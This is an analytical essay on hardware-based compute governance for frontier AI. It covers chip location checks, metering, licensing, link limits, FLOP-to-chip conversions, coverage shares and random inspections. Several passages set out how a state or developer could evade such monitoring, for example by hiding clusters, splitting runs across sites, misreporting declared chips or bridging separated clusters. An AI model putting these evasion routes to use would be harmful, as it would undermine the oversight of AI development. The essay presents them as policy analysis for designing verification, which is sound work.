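# How much compute hardware governance must cover before it constrains frontier training

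## Chips, training runs and what governing a chip means

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing hardware it runs on. Export bans on advanced chips are the best-known example. Newer proposals would put the rules into the hardware itself, through a feature on the chip or a device at the site that houses it. These rules would apply only to the chips they cover. How much of the world's AI hardware must they cover before they limit what anyone can train?

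Compute hardware here means accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point, and Google's TPUs are a rival design. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed to draw images on a screen. Drawing an image involves doing the same simple calculation on many numbers at once, and neural networks, the technology behind current AI, involve much the same work on a far larger scale.

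Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip with 2.5 times the H100's peak speed counts as 2.5 H100e. The conversion ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, which also affect how well a chip trains models. No chip runs at its peak for long, because chips sit idle while waiting for data, other chips or repairs. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a training run achieves.

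At 40% utilisation, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount above which a former US executive order required developers to report a model. A hundred thousand H100s would need about a month. Developers link chips together mainly to save this time, but also because the largest models do not fit on one chip. They split the model across some chips and the training data across others. The chips frequently exchange the corrections each has calculated, and if the links are slow, expensive hardware sits idle while it waits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats fast links as a key requirement for training the most capable models, and gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of the scale. A frontier cluster is a set of linked accelerators large enough to train a model near the current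 limit of capability in a few months.

Such a cluster can be used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. In pretraining, a model predicts what comes next in a very large body of text and other data, and its parameters are adjusted after each batch to reduce its errors. This is one long job in which all the chips must stay synchronized. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts. Inference means running a finished model to answer questions or do work. One copy needs few chips, but a popular service runs many copies. The same chips can switch among all three uses, which complicates any rule that covers only training. Software can distinguish training from inference today, but Ansari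 (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that this may grow harder as their computation patterns converge.

### Why hardware looks governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through chips, based on four properties of compute. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need large buildings and a great deal of power. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. By contrast, people anywhere can freely copy a published algorithm, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed.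 Finally, few firms produce it. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

Regulators could govern high-end AI chips and leave almost all other electronics alone. These chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to a figure that O'Gara and colleagues cite.

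These properties are uneven, though. A satellite photograph can reveal a data centre but not what runs inside it, and Sastry and colleagues concede that a state could hide one underground or within another industrial plant. Concentration probably matters most for hardware rules, because a feature that a handful of firms adopt will reach nearly all new chips. It helps much less with chips already sold, and it may not last. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and Ansari found that assessments of how far it lags differ widely. Ansari also takes seriously Mueller's more basic objection that AI compute is simply distributed computing, so governing it as a general capability would mean controlling computing infrastructure everywhere.

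### What a mechanism can do

A hardware governance mechanism is a feature on a chip, or a device attached to its server or site, that reports, verifies or limits how the chip is used. Most proposed mechanisms perform one or more of four functions.

The simplest way to govern a chip is to verify where it is. Satellite positioning does not work well for this, because the signals are too weak to pass through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The favoured alternative is to measure delay. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns an answer signed with a key that only it holds, and the server times the exchange. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge cannot have come from more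 than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several landmarks narrows the area. An owner can add delay to make a chip look farther away than it is, but cannot make it look nearer unless the key leaves the chip or someone corrupts a landmark. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, rates delay-based schemes the most promising approach. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that they can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. It adds that the method cannot show who is using the chip, who may be working over the internet from another country.

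A mechanism can also meter what a chip does. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a protected part of the chip records its activity and signs the record with its private key, so that an outsider can check that the record came from that chip. Adding up the records of all the chips in a training run would give the run's total compute. But if a developer reports only half the cluster, the total will show only half the compute, and accurate meters on the reported chips will not reveal the omission. The H100 already has counters for operations, link traffic and power. Ansari considers them the weakest form of metering against an owner who wants to cheat, because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them.

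Licensing goes further, since it can stop a chip from working. A regulator issues the chip a cryptographic licence that expires after a set amount of computation. Without a new licence, the chip slows drastically, to 1% of its normal speed in a version from the research organisation RAND. This is usually called offline licensing, and the chip needs no outside contact between renewals. The circuitry can be small. One design that Ansari reviews scatters up to 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. The total is up to about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100, although Ansari doubts that blocks so small leave room for defences against physical attack.

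Finally, a mechanism can limit the links between chips so that they remain useful for modest jobs but nobody can join enough of them for a frontier run. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer authorises a group of chips to communicate quickly among themselves and only slowly with anything else. One proposal would limit communication outside the set to 1 gigabyte a second, compared with up to 900 over an H100's own fast connections. A more flexible version caps how many chips may connect and lets a regulator raise or lower the cap. Both versions must allow failed chips to be replaced. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that an owner who can tamper with just a few devices might use them as bridges to carry the averaged corrections between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

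### New chips and existing sites

How quickly a governance mechanism could spread depends on whether it needs new silicon or only new software or firmware on chips that already have the right security hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the main proposal for a general-purpose governance device, examines options ranging from software changes to custom chips. Its full version would put a separate "guarantee processor" next to the accelerator, inside an enclosure that detects tampering.

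A regulator can also install monitoring equipment at the site without modifying the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the cables between chips, which could report how much energy the chips draw and how they communicate. These devices do not reveal the computation itself. They work on old chips, provided the regulator knows where the site is and has access to it. Features built into the chips do not require anyone to find the site, but chips made before those features were introduced lack them. Offline licensing and fixed sets do not exist on current hardware, and according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), nobody can add them later to chips that lack certain firmware. This gap in coverage lasts as long as the existing chips stay useful.

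### What exists in late 2026

Ansari graded 20 mechanisms, including administrative ones such as export controls, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Most of the deployable ones observe or report, or rely on paperwork and refusal of service. Mechanisms that would let a chip enforce a limit on its owner are at the speculative end. The table sorts the four functions by how deployable they are, taking into account products released since Ansari's grading.

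| Function | Available in some form | Still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Verify location | Software that times signals to servers, on recent Nvidia chips | Location hardware that resists a determined owner |
| Meter use | Chip counters, cloud billing records, site power readings | Signed compute totals that an owner cannot falsify |
| Require a licence | Refusal of service by cloud companies | Licence checks and off-switches on AI chips |
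| Limit links | Cluster software under the owner's control | Fixed sets and adjustable caps |

The most advanced product in use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia announced it as an optional service that data-centre operators install on their own machines to monitor GPU health. It sends readings on power, temperature and errors to Nvidia's cloud. It can also perform attestation, in which the GPU signs measurements of its own firmware and a remote service compares them with the expected values. The tool infers location from communication with Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for US export-control audits,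 but it gave no start date. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would legally require location checks, was still before Congress that month, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, about as many as a single frontier training run might use. NVIDIA describes the software as read-only, meaning it can monitor machines but cannot change their configuration. With it, NVIDIA supports attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The H100 hardware itself seems capable of attestation, since Intel (2026) offers a service that attests H100s, singly or several at a time.

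Enforcement on the chip is much further away. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, published in July 2026, still classed most such mechanisms as policy proposals rather than designs an engineer could build. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates for verification between rival states, which range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A middling forecast cited by Ansari allows 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and four more years for the new chips to become widespread enough. On that schedule, if work began at the end of 2026, enough of the chips would be in use sometime between 2032 and 2034.

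### The question of coverage

Until then, and quite possibly afterwards, only some chips will have a working mechanism. Governed compute is the compute that such a mechanism covers, and the rest is ungoverned. The coverage share is governed compute divided by the world's total AI compute.

Suppose the world has 10 million H100e and a rule binds 9 million of them, for a coverage share of 90%. If the remaining million all belong to the one state whose training runs the rule was meant to stop, that state still has enough for ten clusters of 100,000, and the rule fails. If the same million are instead scattered among thousands of universities and small firms, with a few hundred chips each, the coverage share is still 90%, but there may be no one who can gather enough chips for a frontier run. The two cases differ in their assemblable fraction, the part of all ungoverned compute that a single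 actor could gather for one training run. A rule that binds only 10% of the world's chips could be enough if the actor it targets depends on those chips and has no way of getting others.

Near-total coverage means governing almost every accelerator in the world, regardless of owner, so that the remaining chips are too few to matter, whoever holds them. Targeted coverage means governing only the chips that named developers or a specific adversary hold or could obtain. Comparing the two requires knowing how many chips a dangerous training run takes.

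## From a training-compute threshold to a number of chips

Laws on frontier AI usually set their limits in FLOP, whereas a hardware rule applies to chips. Converting one into the other takes a single division. Over a whole run, each chip performs its peak speed multiplied by its utilisation and by the length of the run in seconds, so:

chips needed = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

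An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation it performs about 396 trillion a second, or about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP over 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Ten times the compute would need ten times as many chips over the same period, and doubling the training time would halve the number needed.

The table also gives the power such a cluster draws and the cost of renting it. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, so the power column assumes 1.4 kilowatts a chip. The last column uses a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the range assumed in the research group Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

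| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | $1–2 million |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | $11–21 million |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 megawatts | $105–210 million |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 410 megawatts | $1.1–2.1 billion |

A cluster for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run would fit into an ordinary commercial data centre. Even one for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would draw well under the 100 megawatts that distinguished the largest sites in 2023. This weakens the argument that large runs are easy to detect by their size and power use, though the argument is much stronger at 10²⁷ FLOP.

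### What changes the count

The 40% figure suits a well-run pretraining job on good hardware. For the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation. At those rates, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes between 33,000 and 78,000 chips. Utilisation is lower still in reinforcement learning, because producing the model's attempts leaves more of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix.

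If half the compute in a 10²⁶ FLOP run goes to pretraining at 40% utilisation and half to reinforcement learning at 10%, the run needs about 73,000 H100s. This is two and a half times the number in the table, and reinforcement learning accounts for four-fifths of the chips.

Training in a lower-precision number format can reduce the chip count again. An H100 can process about twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones, and the legal thresholds are based on the number of operations, regardless of format. At the same utilisation, a developer who trained entirely in 8-bit could reach 10²⁶ operations with about 15,000 H100s.

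Newer chips lower the count further. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, are about 2.5 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. About 12,000 of them could complete the run in 100 days, on perhaps 25 megawatts, or 6,000 if the developer used 8-bit numbers throughout. Utilisation would probably fall somewhat, since memory and links have not sped up as much as arithmetic. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, as Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread. The H100 is only twice as fast, so one Rubin chip counts for 2.2 times as many H100-equivalents in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

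The same legal threshold can therefore correspond to 6,000 chips or 78,000. A regulator who sets a rule as a number of chips has to specify which chips and revise the number with each generation. Counting in H100-equivalents solves only part of this problem, because the developer still chooses the number format and determines much of the utilisation.

### Where the thresholds come from

The two most common training-compute thresholds in legislation are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the company that provides such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

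President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to report any model trained with more compute than that, describe how they secured it, and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on entering office, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, also used 10²⁶ to identify the models it controlled (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The Trump administration abandoned that rule too, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the main state laws on frontier AI, now use the same threshold.

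Neither number is based on an experiment showing that models below it are safe and models above it are dangerous. When Biden signed the order, no known model had reached 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset to do so.

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds on practical grounds. More training compute generally lowers a model's prediction error in a regular pattern, which researchers call a scaling law, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the total compute before training starts, and an outsider can check it afterwards. Particular abilities follow compute much less regularly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of arithmetic in GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Small versions scored close to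 zero, and the score jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. No one could have used the prediction-error curve to work out where the jump would occur. The same presumably holds for more dangerous skills.

Both works therefore recommend using a threshold as a filter to select models for closer examination. Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower it, but say regulators might raise it if the models it catches turn out to pose little risk, or if it burdens too many small developers. The number of models above the threshold is growing. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (plausibly 10 to 80), and over 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning expected 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10²⁵.

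A compute threshold can be crude if it only selects training runs for closer examination. Hardware governance often uses the same thresholds to decide which runs to stop. If a chip or a treaty inspector stops only runs of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, a dangerous run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP goes ahead with no second check, so the threshold has to be low enough to catch dangerous runs on its own.

The executive order also set a threshold closer to a chip count. As Heim and Koessler mention, it required reports on large computing clusters, whatever their owners used them for. The threshold was a peak of 10²⁰ operations a second at a single site, or about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster of 29,000 H100s would have been far below that but could still have trained a model of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A threshold on cluster size has to assume a maximum training time, and this one matched the order's own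 threshold for models only for runs of about a month.

### What the strongest models use

Until December 2026 outsiders mostly had to guess how much compute the strongest models took, because developers keep the figures secret from competitors, and the guesses were high. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, arguing that it would burden small developers more than large ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) put leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times the proposed threshold. The formula converts 10²⁷ FLOPs to 290,000 H100s running for 100 days.

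Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own runs were much smaller. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took much less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), gave the same information in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay on how developers might agree to slow down.

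Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, Kaplan also thought that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI had earlier made progress without a larger run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was short of time and focused on post-training a smaller model.

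The disclosure supports a policy that Anthropic already favoured. Since June 2026, the company has asked legislators to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. IT之家 relays McCandlish's argument that a threshold of 10²⁶ misses capable models, and that an incident involving the AI model host Hugging Face escaped regulation for this reason. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than most rivals, so it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than them. The company is therefore not obviously arguing for its own advantage, although Sacks would answer that a company of its size can easily bear the cost. The figures also suggest that forecasts of how many models will pass 10²⁶ were too high. Epoch AI's median projection assumed that the compute of the largest runs would grow 4.6-fold a year.

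### Whether reinforcement learning counts

A training-compute total for a 2026 model needs to include reinforcement learning to be informative. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1%, and at most about 14% in the large cases that they knew of. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, but that later stages have since become much more important.

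OpenAI's models show how much those stages can contribute. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same error after pretraining, according to figures that 机器之心 reproduces, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a combined index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower error after pretraining than any of them, yet scored only 137.

Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. McCandlish clarified this on X, according to the LessWrong user backslashN, who links to the reply. It is less clear whether the figure also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The preamble to the EU Act counts that compute, so a model could be below a threshold by one definition and above it by another.

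Because the reinforcement learning stage uses chips less efficiently, 29,000 H100s is probably too low for a Claude model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The 73,000 in the mixed example may be closer, but Anthropic has not said how it divides a run between the two stages.

### Are compute treaties in trouble?

BackslashN concluded from the disclosure that if near-frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to train them, or may be already. But most proposals for an international agreement on AI rely on verifying compute, and they assume that inspectors will know of every cluster large enough to matter. One of them, Plan A, would even require developers to publish their algorithmic advances, on the reasoning that nobody outside the monitored clusters would have the compute to exploit them.

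Nesov, who has published detailed estimates of training runs, replied that this reads too much into the word "most". The statement is compatible with Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The relevant quantity for a treaty is the compute that the more dangerous capabilities require. In Nesov's hypothetical example, Fable 5, released in June 2026, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and techniques discovered since then make training three times as efficient. Someone with those techniques would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match Fable 5, and more to match its successor, Fable 5.2.

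Nesov is right about what the statement leaves open, but the example is still discouraging for hardware governance. By the formula, the original run would have needed about 88,000 H100s for 100 days, and the later one only 29,000, or about 12,000 Blackwell chips. The inputs are also guesses. In the same comment, Nesov halved an earlier estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to about 25,000.

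A second reply to backslashN drew a narrower conclusion, which the evidence supports better. Covert projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long, but compute governance would still gain some time.

How hard a treaty is to enforce also depends on what it is meant to prevent. Developers are still scaling up, and Nesov expects Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 440,000 H100s running for 100 days. Inspectors could catch runs of that size even if the treaty set a high limit. To stop anyone else from reaching the capabilities of 2026, they would have to find clusters of a few tens of thousands of chips, and perhaps smaller ones.

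### The research behind the run

Leading developers have far more chips than these runs would occupy. They use many of the chips to serve users and much of the rest for research, which includes testing ideas at small scale, generating synthetic data and training models they never release.

Denain and Wu estimated how small a share of spending on research compute goes to final training runs. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had disclosed this spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. For each model the companies had released, Denain and Wu divided the training compute by the chips' peak speed times their utilisation to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price to get a cost. They added up each company's costs and compared the sum with its total spending on research compute. They then compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

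| Developer | Spending on research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. The percentages are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of operations.

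Anthropic's budget suggests a similar imbalance. The company spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI relies on. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that would rent 156,000 to 312,000 H100s for a year. A single run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about 3% to 5% of that amount. The small runs Anthropic disclosed are therefore consistent with its large demand for chips.

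Individual discoveries can take very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates the compute used to develop techniques that developers of open models have adopted. FlashAttention, a faster way of performing a central calculation in language models, took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to develop. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do that in 18 days. More of the compute goes into trying many ideas, most of which fail, and finding out which of the others still work at scale.

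A developer that follows the leaders can avoid much of this compute use by reading papers, picking up rumours or training on a leading model's output. One would therefore expect followers to use a larger share of their compute for final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

A pioneer could need many more chips than a follower. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days, which is about 8,000 H100s for a full year. A pioneer that trained one such model a year, and used the same share of its compute for final runs as OpenAI did in 2024, would keep about 80,000 H100s busy all year. A follower that already had the training recipe might need little more than the 8,000 used for the run itself. A state with 50,000 H100s not covered by a hardware rule would probably struggle to lead the field, but it could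 train a copy of last year's best model.

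## The share covered and the compute left uncovered

A state needs about 29,000 H100s that no hardware rule covers to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. A simple inequality gives the share of compute that rules would have to cover so that the state could obtain too few uncovered chips.

Let S be the world's stock of AI compute in H100e, c the coverage share, f the assemblable fraction and N the number of H100e that the run needs. The ungoverned stock is (1 − c)S, and one actor can gather f(1 − c)S of it. A run outside governance is possible when:

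f(1 − c)S ≥ N

Rearranging this gives the coverage share above which the run becomes impossible:

c* = 1 − N / (fS)

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the same idea, without the algebra, that any capacity large enough to break an agreement has to be under control. It uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so 20 million H100e is a convenient round figure for S. The table shows the coverage share required to rule out a 100-day run for illustrative values of f.

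| Ungoverned chips one actor can gather | 10²⁶ FLOP, stock of 20 million | 10²⁷ FLOP, stock of 20 million | 10²⁶ FLOP, stock of 200 million | 10²⁷ FLOP, stock of 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.86% | 98.6% | 99.99% | 99.86% |
| A tenth | 98.6% | 85.5% | 99.86% | 98.6% |
| A hundredth | 85.5% | None | 98.6% | 85.5% |

The same few percentages recur because only the ratio of N to fS matters. The "none" applies to an actor who could gather at most 200,000 chips even without governance, too few for a run that needs 290,000.

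Covering a fixed percentage of compute constrains training less as the total stock grows, because the uncovered amount grows too. Covering 98.6% of 20 million H100e leaves 280,000 uncovered. An actor who can gather a tenth of the uncovered compute has 28,000 H100e, slightly less than a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. If the stock grows to 200 million and the percentage stays the same, that actor has 280,000, enough for nine such runs at once.

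The coverage share can be high even when the amount of ungoverned compute has not fallen. Suppose that every chip made from today carries a governance mechanism, that the 20 million chips already in use do not, and that the total stock grows to 200 million. The coverage share reaches 90%, but all 20 million ungoverned chips remain in use until they wear out.

The required share also depends on the compute limit a rule sets, and proposed limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international agreements, four of which ban training runs above a set amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. If the total stock is 20 million chips and an actor can gather 1% of the ungoverned ones, the 10²⁴ limit requires 99.86% coverage and the 10²⁷ limit requires none.

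### What keeps the assemblable fraction below one

Uncovered chips are spread across many owners, who may not want to sell or lend them, and across different places with slow links between them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the Plan A proposal, puts the largest successful decentralised training run at about 0.1% of frontier scale. It also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers. Nobody could enlist that many in secret, so it is reasonable to leave ordinary devices out of S for now.

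Distance between data centres may not hold back a state for long. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a training run split across 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. They argue that a government determined to break an agreement could afford this even if the split raised the cost by 30%.

The fraction f would probably also rise with coverage. Once most chips are useless for a forbidden run, anyone planning one will pay more for the remaining chips, and the owners of those chips will have more reason to sell. The table holds f fixed as c increases, so it may make high coverage look safer than it is.

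### Chance and choice

A tiny coverage share can look surprisingly powerful. Suppose that a mechanism recognises a forbidden run and reports it, and that a developer draws n chips at random from the world's stock. The chance that at least one of them has the mechanism is:

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

If 0.1% of chips are governed (c) and the developer draws 30,000 chips for its cluster (n), it can expect about 30 governed chips, and the chance of drawing none is roughly 1 in 10 trillion. Even 0.01% coverage would expose the run 95% of the time.

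In practice, developers buy chips in large batches of one model, so a feature introduced with a new generation will be on every chip in a batch or on none. If whole clusters are either governed or ungoverned, a developer who pays no attention to governance has a 0.1% chance of ending up with a governed one. A developer who wants to avoid governance can reduce that chance to zero, because 19.98 million of the 20 million chips are available without it.

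The calculation also applies only to reporting mechanisms. If the 30 governed chips stopped working without reporting anything, the developer would lose 0.1% of the cluster and replace them.

### Inspecting a sample of governed chips

Randomness is much more useful when the inspector chooses which chips to check. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes such a scheme for chips already under governance. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) At random moments, each chip's firmware records a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The owner records every training run in enough detail for someone to repeat parts of it. Inspectors then pick chips at random and check that the owner still has them and has not tampered with them. They also compare the chips' fingerprints with the owner's records, and one chip from a forbidden run is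 enough to expose it.

Suppose that a fraction b of the chips took part in the run, and that each of those holds an incriminating fingerprint with probability q. Then k random inspections all miss the run with probability (1 − bq)ᵏ. To catch it with probability p, inspectors need:

k = log(1 − p) / log(1 − bq)

For a 90% chance of detection and a small b, this is about 2.3 divided by bq. Shavit assumes one fingerprint every ten days on average and a 30-day inspection period, which makes q about 95%. The table gives Shavit's results for year-long runs on H100s running at full speed throughout. The three larger runs are projections.

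| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s used for a year | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | Too few chips for the run | 58 |

Large runs inside a governed pool therefore take few inspectors to catch. By the same formula, finding 29,000 H100s hidden among 20 million governed ones would take about 1,700 inspections over the 100 days of the run. Six people could do this if each checked 1,000 chips a year, which is the minimum Shavit expects of one inspector. Catching smaller runs takes far more staff. Shavit calculates that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232 inspectors, compared with the roughly 280 that the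 International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

An owner gains little by changing how many chips a run uses and for how long. Using a tenth of the chips for ten times as long makes each inspection less likely to include one of them, but it also exposes the run to ten times as many rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that stretching a run as much as a hundredfold lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection.

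Inspectors cannot sample chips that are missing from their list. Shavit acknowledges that owners already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2023, many without the necessary security features, and that these chips set a minimum size for the training runs the scheme can detect. Shavit would also let owners exempt some chips from logging until firmware can reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling. Exempting 1% of 20 million chips would leave 200,000 unlogged, enough for six simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

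A violator can also combine hidden chips with unreported work on declared ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat these as separate things to check. They expect a violator normally to choose whichever route inspectors watch less closely, but note that small violations on both routes could add up. For example, a state that needs 29,000 H100s for a training run could use 15,000 hidden ones and misreport what 14,000 declared ones are doing.

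Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre might show that it took no part in a violation, by accounting for what its chips have done and demonstrating that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for one. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that is 29% of the hours available in 100 days, so fairly crude accounts would reveal the gap. Across 20 million H100s, it is less than 0.15% of the hours available in the same period. Even if every site's accounts were accurate to within 1%, an actor who controlled enough of the sites could split the run among them and hide it within the errors.

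### Four meanings of "constrain"

The inequality tests whether governance prevents a run altogether. People who want to constrain frontier training may settle for delaying a run, keeping a rival well behind the leading governed developers, or making cheating likely to be caught. Growth in the world's stock of compute affects these aims differently.

| Aim | What success depends on | If the stock grows tenfold at the same coverage share |
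|---|---|---|
| Prevent a run | Ungoverned compute one actor can gather | Ten times as much to gather |
| Delay a run | Ungoverned compute one actor can gather | A tenth of the delay |
| Keep a rival behind | The rival's compute relative to the leader's | No change, if both grow equally |
| Catch cheating with governed chips | The run's share of the governed pool | Ten times as many inspections for the same run |
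| Catch cheating with hidden chips | The size and visibility of hidden sites | More chips to hide |

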